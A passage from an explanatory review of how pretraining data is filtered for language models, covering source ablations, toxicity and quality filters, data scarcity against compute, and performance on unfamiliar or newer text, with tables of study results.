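| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| Books | 93% | −2.7% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
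| OpenWebText2 | 93% | −1.4% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Legal texts | 91% | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| Academic papers | 87% | +0.2% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Social sources | 99% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

Removing Common Crawl, the largest source, did the most damage to question answering. Books made up only 7% of the data, but removing them did more than half as much damage. Removing books also reduced toxic generation more than removing any other source, which is consistent with books contributing to it.

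General web text helped even with specialist questions. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2% without the academic papers. The researchers suspect that web pages and books already cover many academic subjects. Scores on biomedical questions, however, fell by 5.8% without the biomedical papers and by 4.6% without Common Crawl. A developer who approves only specialist sources could therefore end up with a model that is worse at some of the subjects those sources cover.

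The questions don't test programming, so developers can infer little about whether they need code from the small effect of removing it. Small differences between sources may also be due to chance. Scores on web questions fell by at least 2.5% whichever source the researchers removed, and by 3.7% without the social sources, which make up about 1% of the data. It seems more likely that the baseline model happened to do well on these questions than that every source mattered so much.

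### Limits of the study

The models are small by current standards and were trained on little text. Reflection's Beam model, for example, was trained on about 130 times as many tokens. Longpre and colleagues had to fix their list of experiments in advance because of the cost, and did not repeat training runs to measure how much results vary. They could not release the models or code, so other researchers can't run new tests on the same models.

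The researchers fine-tuned models for individual tasks but did not train them to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Such post-training might remove the differences in toxic generation, or work better on some of these base models than on others. They also used only one classifier for each trait, so another reference set or toxicity classifier might give different results.

### Evidence from other experiments

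No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison with larger models, but several have tested one kind of filter. The benefit of quality filtering has held up fairly well. Parmar and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens and found that quality filtering raised average accuracy from 58.93% to 59.50%. Their filter combined hand-written rules with a measure of how well a simple language model trained on high-quality sources could predict each page. The classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu also improved benchmark scores, though the advantage may disappear when developers have enough compute to train large models on all the data, including what a filter would remove.

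The evidence on toxicity filtering is more mixed. A few months before the 28-model study, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested filtering with the amount of data held constant in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They divided their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and replaced the 4.1% that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above with non-toxic samples. In models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, this reduced the probability of toxic generation by 17% on average. Scores rose by less than 1% on five standard benchmarks and by 2.5% on four tests of recognising offensive text.

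The results were similar for an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Toxic generation fell by 19.6% and benchmark scores by only 0.1%, while recognition improved by 11.5%. This contradicts the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found, although the recognition tests differed. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave each model 32 labelled examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

They also trained a 357-million-parameter model after removing toxic documents without replacing them. Its benchmark scores fell by 1% and its recognition scores by 8%. This is weak evidence that toxicity filtering does harm only when it leaves less data, because the filter removed just 2.5% of documents, which seems too few for the lost text alone to cause an 8% drop. The comparison also changed two things at once, because this filter removed whole documents while the other replaced samples.

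Results from the Dolma corpus were more favourable to toxicity filtering. Soldaini and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hateful and sexual content, removed the sentences the classifiers flagged, and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. Filtering improved benchmark results, and a strict threshold that removed roughly 30 to 35% of the text generally did better than a mild one that removed 5 to 7%, the opposite of the pattern on C4. They still chose the mild threshold for Dolma because they needed the text.

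Removing sentences instead of whole documents may have limited the damage. The strict threshold was also only 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, the filter discards a third of the web, probably including a lot of text that is merely informal or badly written, so it may partly work as a quality filter.

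## Breadth of capability, data supply and compute

A strict allowlist filter removes text on subjects that the approved sources cover poorly, so the model learns less about them. It also leaves less text overall. This shortage matters more in a long training run, because the model has to train on the same documents repeatedly.

### Models trained on narrow approved text

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to train on a small amount of text chosen or written to teach. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, phi-1, which had 1.3 billion parameters and about 7 billion tokens of training data. A classifier selected roughly 6 billion of those tokens from code and programming discussions for their educational value, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the rest as textbooks and exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval,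 a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, a 2023 model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens, solved 34%. But phi-1 was good only at Python, and its developers reported that it knew little about less common programming libraries.

The gaps were easier to see in later phi models, which were meant for general use. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5, but did poorly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The weak recall was partly deliberate, since the developers would remove facts such as the result of a Premier League match from a small model's data to leave more room for reasoning.

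The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text. It matched or beat phi-3-medium, a model of similar size whose training data also included filtered web pages, on MMLU and on tests of mathematics and code, but scored about 15 points lower on TriviaQA. Adding rewritten web pages to the training data roughly halved that gap. The final phi-4 drew about 30% of its training tokens from original or rewritten web pages.

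*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a more recent dataset with an even narrower base. It contains almost 80 billion synthetic tokens in eight languages, generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 1.4 million tokens per article. This method gets around the shortage of text, but it can add subjects only if the generating models bring in knowledge from outside the articles. Most developers now use generated text as one of several kinds of training data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call it a standard component of training.

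Openly licensed corpora are narrow because copyright limits what they can include. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The models performed about as well overall as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used unlicensed text and similar amounts of training compute. The Common Pile models did well on academic knowledge and code, but less well on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations that research papers, government documents and code rarely describe. Both Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that openly licensed and public-domain text is enough to train a model of that generation.

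Public-domain books add fairly little data. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 such volumes from Harvard's library, totaling 242 billion tokens. Recent models with downloadable weights have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). A 15-trillion-token run on the Harvard books alone would go through them about 62 times. Marin, the open model project that Held describes, uses these books and research papers from the Common Pile as small parts of its training mixture.

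### RefinedWeb and the case for the open web

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), Penedo, Malartic and colleagues challenged many developers' belief that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. They claimed that web data alone could outperform curated corpora. They blocked millions of unwanted sites and any address containing certain combinations of words, kept pages that a program identified as English, used hand-written rules to filter out repetitive or malformed text, and removed duplicates. They avoided quality classifiers because these can introduce biases.

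RefinedWeb contains about 5 trillion tokens, and models trained on it scored higher on the researchers' benchmarks than models trained on the Pile, which combines many curated sources. This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to approve sources one by one. It is weaker evidence for light filtering, because the filtering rules and deduplication together removed almost 90% of the pages. A year later, DCLM-Baseline improved on similar rules by adding a quality classifier.

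The web is still the main source of pretraining data. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that about 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl, and that current open models still rely on it, while the largest companies seem to have moved to their own crawlers.

### What strict classifiers cost

Quality classifiers have made small training runs much more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and public corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The data gains came from wider crawls and better text extraction as well as filtering. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic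 steps of training), tens of millions of times less than the largest commercial runs, so the ratio of data gains to model gains may be quite different at commercial scale.

Strict filters can leave too little data for long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline are so heavily filtered that they are less suitable for runs of 15 trillion tokens, the length used for Llama 3.1. Their dataset, also called Nemotron-CC, combines several classifiers so that a page can qualify in more than one way, relies less on hand-written rules, and adds rephrased text.

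| Corpus | Tokens (trillions) | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 0.24 | 62 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 12 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 4 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 2.4 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found earlier that returns from repeated text diminish after about four passes, which would put DCLM-Baseline at the limit. It is probably past that limit. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, 1.9 trillion of that dataset's tokens are synthetic, which leaves 4.4 trillion real ones, four times as many unique real tokens as DCLM has. If so, DCLM-Baseline contains only about 1.1 trillion unique tokens, and one pass through it already repeats a lot of text.

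Strict filters also differ in breadth. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites NVIDIA's results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens each. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu has enough text for this run without repetition, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain its low score. A filter that selects for school-style teaching seems to leave out text that helps with other tasks.

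Gains also seem uneven in NVIDIA's longer run. A model trained on Nemotron-CC for 15 trillion tokens beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU and 3.1 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science test, but by only 0.5 on average across ten tasks. If the ten included MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the model scored about 0.4 points below Llama on average across the other eight.

Some benchmark gains may also come from contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. In a 2026 paper, Godey and colleagues found that neural quality classifiers make contamination worse. This seems plausible, since a page of exam questions with answers resembles the educational text such classifiers are trained to select.

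### Why the best threshold depends on compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues studied the trade-off between data quality and supply in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), using models trained on images and their captions. The best examples help most the first time a model trains on them and less with each repetition. After enough repetitions, a new example of lower quality helps more than repeating a better one. Goyal and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the best filtering threshold for a given compute budget, and concluded that developers with more compute should filter less aggressively.

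As an invented example, suppose a crawl holds 1 trillion tokens of excellent text and 4 trillion of ordinary text. On the first pass, a token of excellent text is worth 1 unit and a token of ordinary text is worth 0.4. Each further pass is worth half as much as the one before. The table gives the total value in trillions of units.

| Training budget | Excellent text only | All text, used evenly | Best possible mix |
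|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 trillion tokens | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.90 |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.97 | 2.86 | 3.10 |

With a budget of 1 trillion tokens, the strict filter is almost twice as good as no filter. At 6 trillion, it is much worse than no filter, because the sixth pass over the excellent text is worth only about 0.03 per token. The best mix at that budget uses the excellent text twice and the ordinary text once, which cannot be achieved with a threshold alone.

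The crossover point depends on how quickly text loses value when repeated, and the evidence on this is mixed. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that repeating high-quality text to match the length of a loosely filtered corpus could give better results than the loose corpus, but they used relatively small compute budgets.

### Training on the whole crawl

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, tests the effects of data filtering when compute is no longer scarce. The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay, which argues that simple methods that use more compute tend to overtake methods built on human judgment.

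For each dataset *D*, the researchers looked for the best result that any amount of training could produce:

*L*\*(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of the loss of a model with *M* parameters trained for *N* steps on *D*.

The researchers could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool used to build DCLM-Baseline and filtered it in five ways. The token counts in the last column are calculated from the retention figures.

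| Filter | What it keeps | Retention | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three of these filters and some similar rules | 13% | 87 |
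| DCLM-Baseline | Documents that also survive the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 |

The researchers trained models of 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text until further passes stopped helping. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. All three are fairly clean, so the test didn't favour models that had learned to predict junk.

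The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Every model of 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models did so sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss, 3.37, and loss was still falling as models grew. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do best on the unfiltered sample. After 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample, it still did better on four of the five filtered versions.

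The DCLM-Baseline filter left only 14 million tokens, far too few for a billion-parameter model, so the researchers enlarged that dataset to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The model trained on it still performed worse than the one trained on the unfiltered sample. Extreme scarcity therefore doesn't explain the result, but the amounts of data were still unequal. The unfiltered sample was almost seven times as large and contained everything that each of the original filters had kept. The experiment shows that the rejected text helps when a model trains on it along with the good text, but it gives no reason to prefer a poor document to a good one.

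The researchers also tested the models on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The results were noisier but roughly followed the same pattern.

### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers also tested whether text worse than the rejected web pages would do harm, by adding two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was documents made from 10,000 invented words, each a random string of three to eight letters. The other was more pages from Common Crawl with all their words in random order. In the largest test, the shuffled pages amounted to eight times the original sample, so about a ninth of the training data was ordinary text.

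The smallest model did worse with either kind of junk than without it, however long it trained. For larger models, the gap shrank, and with shuffled pages it reversed. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them at every dose except the highest, where it was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

Shuffled pages can help because they keep some information. If a page about penguins is scrambled, "penguin", "ice" and "Antarctica" still appear close together, and a model can learn that they are related. The shuffled pages were also new to the model, which had already seen the original sample many times. Random strings carry no such information, but they mostly did little harm to the larger models. A small amount even improved results, possibly because it discouraged the model from memorising its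 data.

The benefit disappears for the first token of a document, where the model cannot yet tell whether the words are in order.

### Why a larger model can absorb bad text

The researchers suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate components, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They illustrate this with a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix of rank *r* to predict an output. The rank limits how many independent patterns the model can represent.

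The data come from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and the inputs are different enough that the tasks can be told apart perfectly. The lowest average squared error that a model of rank *r* can reach is

σ<sub>*r*+1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>*r*+2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + σ<sub>ρ</sub><sup>2</sup> + noise.

The σs measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns. A pattern counts as stronger if its task comes up more often. A model with a rank of at least ρ learns every pattern, and only the unavoidable noise remains. A model with a smaller rank *r* learns only the *r* strongest patterns.

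Suppose good text has a pattern with σ<sup>2</sup> = 4, and junk is so common that its pattern has σ<sup>2</sup> = 9. A rank-1 model learns only the junk pattern, and missing the other adds 4 to its error, all of it on good text. Removing the junk would fix this. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so filtering doesn't help it. The analogy is loose, because a language model is not linear and real junk isn't always easy to recognise. It also explains only why bad text might stop hurting, not why it would help.

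### Text that is wrong

Size does not protect a model from text that looks good but is false. A model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that it is. The researchers derive a formula for when filtering helps in such cases. Let *P* be the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, *k*<sub>right</sub> the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and *k*<sub>wrong</sub> the share of wrong ones it keeps. In their simplified model, filtering reduces the loss on the right answer by

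−log[*P* + (1 − *P*) × *k*<sub>wrong</sub> / *k*<sub>right</sub>].

Filtering lowers the loss only when the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose a filter keeps 50% of right examples and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the original examples are right, the loss falls by 0.51 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If 90% are right, it falls by only 0.08 nats. A very strict filter can do damage by removing nearly everything on a rare subject, including correct pages.

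To estimate how much of the crawl is wrong, the researchers searched it for keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge the pages they found. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. These results are reassuring about textbook facts with rare keywords, but they don't cover subjects on which people deliberately spread falsehoods, where the balance could be quite different.

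### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so the researchers repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. To save compute, they compared the unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb version.

Models needed more passes through larger samples before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. Total training rose from 0.67 billion to about 100 billion tokens, or 150 times as much training for 15 times as much text. Larger models needed fewer passes. With the 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never outperformed filtered text on the largest sample.

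From these crossing points, the researchers estimated how much compute it would take for all 240 trillion tokens to beat their RefinedWeb version. They used the standard approximation

*C* = 6*MN*,

where *C* is the number of FLOPs, *M* the number of parameters and *N* now the total number of training tokens. One estimate assumed 600 tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes through the data. Both gave about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs.

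By the same approximation, a run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or 42 passes through the crawl. With the same compute but only four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The largest training runs the researchers cite used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, 2,000 times less, and they quote a forecast that runs will reach 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030.

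The two estimates agree closely, but both extrapolate from the same measurements to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. Duplicates are also more common in the full crawl than in a small random sample. The crawl ends before 2023, and newer ones contain more machine-written text. The researchers don't know whether that would do harm. For now, they conclude that filtering still matters whenever compute is limited.

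The study provides little evidence about filters for harm. It measured loss and performance on a few question-answering benchmarks, but did not test whether the models wrote toxic text or had learned dangerous facts, and the models had no post-training. A model large enough to learn from scrambled web pages may well learn from rare dangerous documents too, so the argument for keeping low-quality text does not support keeping hazardous text.

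### Weighting text instead of cutting it

A filter gives each document a weight of one or zero. Developers can also keep most of the text and vary how often the model sees each part, as in the best mix in the invented example.

According to Held, the Marin project started with 152 open datasets holding 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens, and removing documents that shared any run of 13 words with a benchmark cut another 13.66 billion. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 200 buckets, using 40 topics and five quality bands. It set the boundaries between quality bands separately for prose, code and mathematics so that good code isn't rated lower for not looking like prose.

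To choose the weights, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights. If a bucket holds *n* tokens and gets a share *w* of a training run of *T* tokens, the model goes through that bucket *wT*/*n* times. For example, if a bucket of 50 billion tokens gets a 1% share of a 10-trillion-token run, the model goes through it twice. If a bucket of 500 billion tokens gets the same share, the model still sees a fifth of it.

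Held argues for keeping weaker text because much of the text a model will process in use is messy. Most of Marin's collection, though, comes from datasets that other organisations had already processed, so their filters have removed many pages before Marin assigns any weights.

Small test models may also give misleading weights. In the Stanford experiments, small models with short training runs did best on strictly filtered text, while larger ones eventually did best with no filter. Weights that suit a small model could therefore leave a large one with too little low-quality text. The regression also bases the weights on benchmark scores, so it does not account for knowledge of subjects that no benchmark tests.

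### Rewriting what a filter would reject

Another way to avoid losing text is to repair it. *Recycling the Web* (2025) starts with pages that pass RefinedWeb's rules, including many that the DCLM-Baseline classifier would reject. A language model rewrites the pages, a filter keeps only the best rewrites, and the researchers add these to DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on the combination scored higher on DCLM's benchmarks than models trained on DCLM-Baseline alone. This method can recover useful content from poorly written pages while keeping the standard for approval high.

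Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaces both text extraction and filtering with a language model. The model receives a web page's raw code and a written description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of pages. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters also predicted text better when trained on this text, with losses per byte up to 12.9% lower than with the other two datasets.

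Running a large model over the entire web would cost too much, so Liang trained a sequence of three small models to imitate the large model. They agree with it on 94.6% of decisions about what to keep. Training on the data they selected lowered the loss by a further 5.3 to 9.1% at the two larger model sizes. The resulting dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens, enough for a 15-trillion-token training run without repeating data.

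These results weaken the assumption that improving text quality requires keeping less text. DCLM discarded so much text partly because it could only accept or reject pages, not edit them. A filter based on a written description can also accept a beekeepers' forum that resembles nothing in a reference set. But the comparison was with other curated datasets at modest scale, and the raw crawl might still overtake Atlantic-CC too, given enough compute.

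## Performance on unfamiliar kinds of text

People give language models text that a pretraining filter might have rejected, such as hurried messages, dialect, specialist notation and news from after training ended. Allowlist filters seem riskier for such text because they tend to drop unfamiliar text that blocklist filters would keep. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The available evidence comes from studies of shuffled text, corpora with different sources and data from different years, and from one comparison of a quality filter with a filter that favours variety.

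### New inputs and new answers

Text can be unfamiliar in two ways. In the first, called covariate shift, the text so far is of a kind that was rare in training, but the right predictions for the next token given that text haven't changed. A bread recipe typed without capitals or punctuation is an unusual input, yet "flour" is still likely to follow "500g of strong white". In the second, the text so far is familiar, but the right next token has changed. A model trained on text from 2015 will give an outdated answer to "The president of the United States is", however well it has learned its data.

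*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* proposes that language models cope well with differences between kinds of text, but do worse on a kind that is too scarce in their training data. A large model can learn separate predictions for cookbooks and forum posts because the preceding words usually reveal which it is continuing. To do this, it needs enough forum posts, or similar text, in its training data. If a filter removes all such text, the model has to extrapolate.

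The benefit of adding shuffled pages disappears at the first token of a document because there are no earlier words to show what kind of text it is. The researchers found this with a 330-million-parameter model and twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and they don't expect larger models to do any better.

A short calculation gives a limit on the harm. If a third of the training documents are in normal order, the best prediction for a first token is the mixture

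*p*(*y*) = ⅓ *p*<sub>normal</sub>(*y*) + ⅔ *p*<sub>shuffled</sub>(*y*).

This is at least a third of *p*<sub>normal</sub>(*y*), so for an ideal model the shuffled text adds at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the loss on that token. That is negligible when spread over a page of 1,000 tokens. The researchers also consider the effect unimportant because most uses involve more than a few tokens. A similar problem could still affect very short prompts that don't indicate what kind of text should follow.

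### Training on clean text and testing on dirty text

Filtering would be less of a worry if training on clean text also made a model better at predicting dirty text. Nait Saada and colleagues turn this idea into a test of data quality, which they call data-conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if

*L*(θ<sub>clean</sub>, *D*<sub>dirty</sub>) ≤ *L*(θ<sub>dirty</sub>, *D*<sub>dirty</sub>).

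Here θ<sub>clean</sub> and θ<sub>dirty</sub> are the weights after equal amounts of training on each dataset, and *L* is the loss. Both models are tested on the dirty data. With perfect training, the clean-data model could never have the lower loss, because training on the dirty data would find the weights that predict it best. Real training is imperfect, so the clean-data model can have the lower loss if a model learns faster from clean text.

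To vary text quality artificially, the researchers first made versions of RedPajama-V2 in which different shares of the documents had their tokens in random order. They trained a model on each version and tested every model on every version. Models trained on cleaner versions mostly did better on a dirtier version than the model trained on that version. The exception was the model trained on text with no shuffled documents, probably because a model needs to train on at least a few shuffled documents to learn to predict them.

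They then divided the crawl into slices by quality score, using OpenOrca as the reference set, and found no such order. Models trained on middle-scoring slices predicted the lowest-scoring 30% of documents better than models trained on that 30%, and the highest-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%. The researchers suggest the middle-scoring slices may be more varied. The result fits their earlier finding that strict filtering can raise the loss on the reference set itself. It also gives little reason to expect training on top-scoring pages to prepare a model for the pages a quality filter rejects.

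The shuffling result was fairly consistent across models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although the benefit of cleaner data became narrower as training data increased. The researchers did not report the same check for the quality slices.

Neither test provides much evidence about how models handle informal human writing. Shuffled pages are artificial, and much low-scoring web text isn't conversation or dialect. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) gives examples from a low-quality part of FineWeb, which more often contains templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments of advertising. Predicting those badly may not matter much. Researchers would need to test models separately on dialect and forum posts to find out whether filtering harms performance on them.

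### Gaps in the training data

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, including academic fields, discussion forums and programming languages. They trained six models of 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each. Three used only text from Common Crawl (C4, the English part of mC4, and RefinedWeb). The others used the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, which combine web pages with sources such as books, research papers and code. All six had the same vocabulary and training settings, and the researchers removed training documents that overlapped with the test text, except for code.

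The models trained only on Common Crawl predicted some kinds of text extremely poorly. The C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on a set of research papers containing a lot of LaTeX typesetting code. That is 18.6 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the model put high probability on wrong tokens. Its perplexity was only 14 on another collection of academic papers, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused more trouble than the academic subject matter. On Max, a programming language for music, perplexity reached 21,652 for the RefinedWeb model and 1,409 for the mC4 model.

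Longer training did not reliably close these gaps and sometimes raised perplexity, whereas the models trained on mixed sources mostly improved steadily. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that applying one set of cleaning rules to a single source completely removed some kinds of language, and that the models did not overcome this "through generalization".

This is good evidence that missing text can matter, but it doesn't show that allowlists are worse than blocklists. The three web corpora relied mainly on hand-written rules, not quality classifiers, and the mixed corpora included some of the same kinds of text as the tests. The results even favour adding approved sources to a web crawl, because those sources can supply formats that the web filter removed, although they are narrow if a developer trains on nothing else.

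Smaller differences in perplexity are harder to interpret. Short posts from Gab, a social network, had higher perplexity than long threads from the message board 4chan, largely because a short post gives the model less context. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that perplexity and performance on tasks did not strictly agree in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on differently selected text.

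### Text from other years

A training cutoff acts like a filter that rejects everything written after a certain date. Longpre and colleagues tested its effects by rebuilding C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They chose five tasks with dated examples: two based on news, two on tweets and one on scientific papers. They fine-tuned each model on one year's examples at a time and tested it on examples from every year, so even the 2013 model could receive fine-tuning examples from the test year.

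Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test. The drop ranged from 0.23 points on the science task and one of the Twitter tasks to 0.73 on one of the news tasks. If the rate were constant, a nine-year gap would lower scores by an average of 3.7 points. Fine-tuning on examples from a different year than the test lowered scores more, by 2.84 points per year, but fine-tuning on examples from the same year did not remove the drop from older pretraining data.

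Performance fell faster when the test text was newer than the pretraining data, but it also fell when the test text was older. The 2022 model did worse than earlier models on text from the Obama years, although its data could include pages from that time. For a model to do well on a kind of text, that text may therefore need to be common enough in its training data, not merely present.

The effect was close to zero in models of 20 million parameters, perhaps because they were too small to use subtle signs of a text's date. This is consistent with the finding that large models tolerate junk, which concerns text added to the data. A cutoff removes text, and even a larger model can't learn from what was removed.

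Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern with newer corpora. They trained 411-million-parameter models on single years of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. For a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t*, they calculated

Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*),

the extra loss compared with a model trained on the test year. It grew steadily with the distance between the years, and grew faster when the test year came later. The three corpora use different filters, so the pattern doesn't depend on one method of filtering.

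Some of the drift comes from changes in which sites were crawled, rather than in how people write. The sharpest yearly change in subject matter came in 2017, when Common Crawl began covering more sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two corpora. Facts in the news also change, so these experiments test unfamiliar inputs and new answers together, and the 0.41 points can't be attributed to unfamiliar wording alone.

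Removing older text from the training data sometimes helps a model predict newer text. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on only the five years of FineWeb before a cutoff date with models trained on all of FineWeb up to that date. The models trained on only recent text were usually better at predicting web pages and biomedical papers from the following year, but had no clear advantage on preprints from other sciences. The researchers recommend sampling old text less often rather than discarding it.

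The order of training data also matters. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated 3-billion-parameter models month by month on 114 web crawls from 2013 to 2024. Models trained only on each new month became much worse at predicting older web pages, and mixing in old pages prevented most of this. The old pages improved performance on stable subjects such as mathematics but worsened it on PyTorch, a fast-changing software library. Applying a strict filter only late in training might likewise cause a model to lose some of what it learned earlier from broader text, though this experiment didn't test that.

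In the C4 snapshots that Longpre and colleagues examined, newer text had lower quality scores. A fixed quality threshold would therefore keep a smaller share of recent pages, making the training data older on average.

### A quality filter against a filter for variety

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. They started with a Common Crawl archive that had already been filtered with hand-written rules and deduplicated, then selected documents with either DCLM's quality classifier or a new method that favours variety. They used computer code as an example of text that the classifier tends to undervalue.

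The method for variety represents each document as a list of numbers and measures how much it differs from the documents already selected. Its score is

ℓ(*z*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> / (*σ<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *λ*).

Each *i* is a direction in the space of possible documents and might loosely correspond to a theme. The document's strength in that direction is *z<sub>i</sub>*, *σ<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> measures how common the direction is among the selected documents, and *λ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A document that lies entirely in a common direction (*σ*<sup>2</sup> = 0.5) scores about 2, while one entirely in a rare direction (*σ*<sup>2</sup> = 0.01) scores about 100. Unfamiliar text therefore gets a high score, whereas a quality classifier would often give it a low one. The method cannot distinguish valuable rare text from junk,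 so it probably depends on the earlier cleaning.

The researchers trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. One set of runs used only web data, while the other took 30% of its data from a separate collection of code. The table gives the loss on code in bits per byte, where lower is better, and average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and common sense.

| Selection of web text | Code loss (web only) | Accuracy (web only) | Code loss (code added) | Accuracy (code added) |
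|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, top 40% | 2.56 | 48.9% | 0.625 | 49.9% |
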